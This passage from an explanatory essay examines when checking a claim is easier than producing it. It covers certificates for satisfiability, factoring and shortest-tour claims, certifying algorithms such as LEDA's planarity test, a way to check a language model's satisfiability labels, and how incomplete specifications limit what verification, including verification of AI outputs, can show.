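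Other replies objected that the halting example compares two different tasks. The producer can choose any program that halts, while the checker must handle any program it is given. If both face the same yes-or-no question, checking never has to be harder than solving, because the checker can ignore the evidence and solve the problem itself. In the hardest Latin-square case, for example, running the solver again would have been faster than checking the refutation, though the researchers would then have had to trust the solver.

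### The same claims with and without a certificate

Several commenters said the producer in the halting example should also have supplied a proof. The table shows how much difference such evidence makes.

| Claim | Easy way to make a true example | Checking the claim alone | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| This formula is satisfiable | Plant a solution | Search for an assignment | The assignment |
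| This formula is unsatisfiable | Include the clauses (x) and (¬x) | Rule out every assignment | A refutation |
| This number is the product of two primes | Multiply two primes | Factor the number | The two primes |
| This round trip is the shortest | Put the cities on a circle and go round it | Rule out every shorter trip | A matching lower bound |
| This program halts | Leave out loops and recursion | Impossible in general | A proof that it halts |

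In every row, a producer can easily make a true example, but checking it may be hard without evidence from the producer. For instance, finding the two primes whose product is 8,633 is harder than checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633.

Random choices make it impractical for a checker to repeat the producer's steps. For example, a program that plants a solution over 75 variables picks one of 2⁷⁵ assignments at random, and the finished formula doesn't show which one.

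A certificate must also be short enough to use, which a refutation may not be.

The claim that a round trip is the shortest possible resembles a claim of unsatisfiability, because it rules out every shorter trip. Applegate, Bixby and colleagues proved such a claim for a trip of length 142,382,641 in *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (2009). The trip's length is easy to add up, but the number of possible trips has more than 380,000 digits, which is too many trips to check one by one.

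Their certificate divides all the trips into groups and gives a lower bound for each group. Every bound is above 142,382,640, and all lengths are whole numbers, so no trip can be shorter than 142,382,641, the length of the trip they give. The original computation took more than 136 years of processor time. Checking the 32 MB certificate took about 569 hours, roughly 2,000 times less.

The checker spent nearly all of those 569 hours confirming 826 of the inequalities behind the bounds by solving smaller versions of the same problem. Checking the bounds themselves took 70 seconds. Applegate and colleagues note that storing more proofs would have cut the checking time considerably but made the file much larger. The hints that LRAT adds to a refutation similarly shorten checking but enlarge the file.

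A certificate that a program halts can be very simple. Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers a and b by repeatedly replacing them with b and the remainder of a divided by b, until the remainder is zero. Each remainder is smaller than the one before and can't be negative, so the program must halt.

A claim about a program helps a checker less when it comes without a proof. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, distinguish finding true statements about a program from checking supplied statements. They make precise the common belief that finding is harder. But they also prove, for both tasks, a version of Rice's theorem, which extends the halting result to other questions about what programs do. So no method can correctly settle every supplied statement either.

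### Programs that return evidence with their answers

Computer scientists can design software to provide evidence for its answers. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys more than a dozen algorithms that return a certificate with every answer. A simple checker then uses the certificate to verify the answer for the given input. The user should also be able to understand why the certificate proves the answer is correct.

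One of their examples asks whether the points of a network can be divided into two groups so that every link joins points in different groups. Suppose five colleagues, A to E, have to form two teams, and these pairs refuse to work together: A and B, B and C, C and D, D and E, and E and A. The algorithm works like this:

1. Put A in the red team.
2. Put B and E in the blue team, because both clash with A.
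3. Put C in the red team because of B, and D in the red team because of E.
4. Look for a clash within a team. C and D are both red and refuse to work together.
5. Trace both back to A. C's place came from A through B, and D's from A through E, which gives the ring A–B–C–D–E–A.

The program answers "no" and returns the ring as its certificate. Teams would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number of people. If there had been no clash, it would have answered "yes" and returned the two teams.

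To accept a "no", the user only needs to see why an odd ring rules out a division. The algorithm also relies on the fact that every network that can't be divided contains such a ring, but the user doesn't need to know this. Similarly, a user checking a refutation has to know that each step is valid, but not that every unsatisfiable formula has a refutation.

Two of the researchers, Mehlhorn and Näher, adopted this approach because of a bug in their software library, LEDA. In 1991 the library gained a test for whether a network can be drawn on paper without any links crossing. Two years later, a researcher sent them a network that the program had declared impossible to draw this way, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. The program implemented a correct algorithm incorrectly.

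They changed the program to also give evidence for a "no", by pointing to part of the network that can't be drawn without crossings. At first this made the program much slower on large networks, and they needed some time to develop a certifying version as efficient as the original.

*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) describes an earlier approach that can test ordinary programs that return no certificate. As McConnell and colleagues describe it, the checker runs the program on further inputs and compares the answers. It rejects a wrong answer with high probability, and it accepts with high probability if the program is right on every input.

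Researchers can use the same idea on a language model that gives only labels. Suppose the model labels a formula satisfiable. The researcher sets x₁ to true and asks whether the remaining formula is satisfiable. If the model answers yes, x₁ stays true, and otherwise it becomes false. The researcher then repeats this for each remaining variable, keeping the earlier values. With 75 variables, 75 extra questions produce a complete assignment, which an ordinary checker can test.

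If all the model's labels were right, the assignment satisfies the formula, so a failed assignment means at least one label was wrong. A model that calls everything satisfiable would set every variable to true, which almost never satisfies a large random formula. This method can't confirm an answer of "unsatisfiable", because there is no assignment to build.

### When the specification leaves something out

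A certificate proves only the stated claim. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts lists, with a proof that its output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and its proof is valid. The person should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

Sorting is easy to specify fully, but many everyday tasks aren't. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI model delta compared to Christiano*, gives the example of choosing the fridge that best serves his long-term values. He couldn't write down a formula for this, and if an AI system gave him a proof that one fridge was best, he couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions described his values correctly.

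A commenter contrasted the fridge problem with counting the satisfying assignments of a formula. Counting is probably hard to check too, but it is precisely defined and can be solved by a simple, slow method. A faster solver or a longer certificate would not make up for the fridge problem's lack of a precise statement.

Wentworth thinks most household goods have flaws that buyers don't notice, such as a desk and chair that slowly give them a sore neck. Commenters replied that testing a chair is still much easier than making one. Both points can be true, because checking may be easier than producing and still miss something important. Wentworth argues that a dangerous AI system could cause disaster if even one property necessary for safety were hard to verify.

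Similarly, in the Instagram example, a user can see that photos load, but not whether some unusual request would expose everyone's private messages. Confirming that no request would do this is much closer to proving a formula unsatisfiable than to checking a sudoku.

Cunningham (2025) predicts in *LLM verification* that essay writers will attach a checklist showing that several language models rated the facts accurate, the argument consistent and the main idea new. Such a checklist could save readers time, but it contains only verdicts, so readers would have to trust the models. If the writer instead listed the passage that supports each factual claim, readers could check the claims themselves, but the list wouldn't show whether the essay had left out an important fact.
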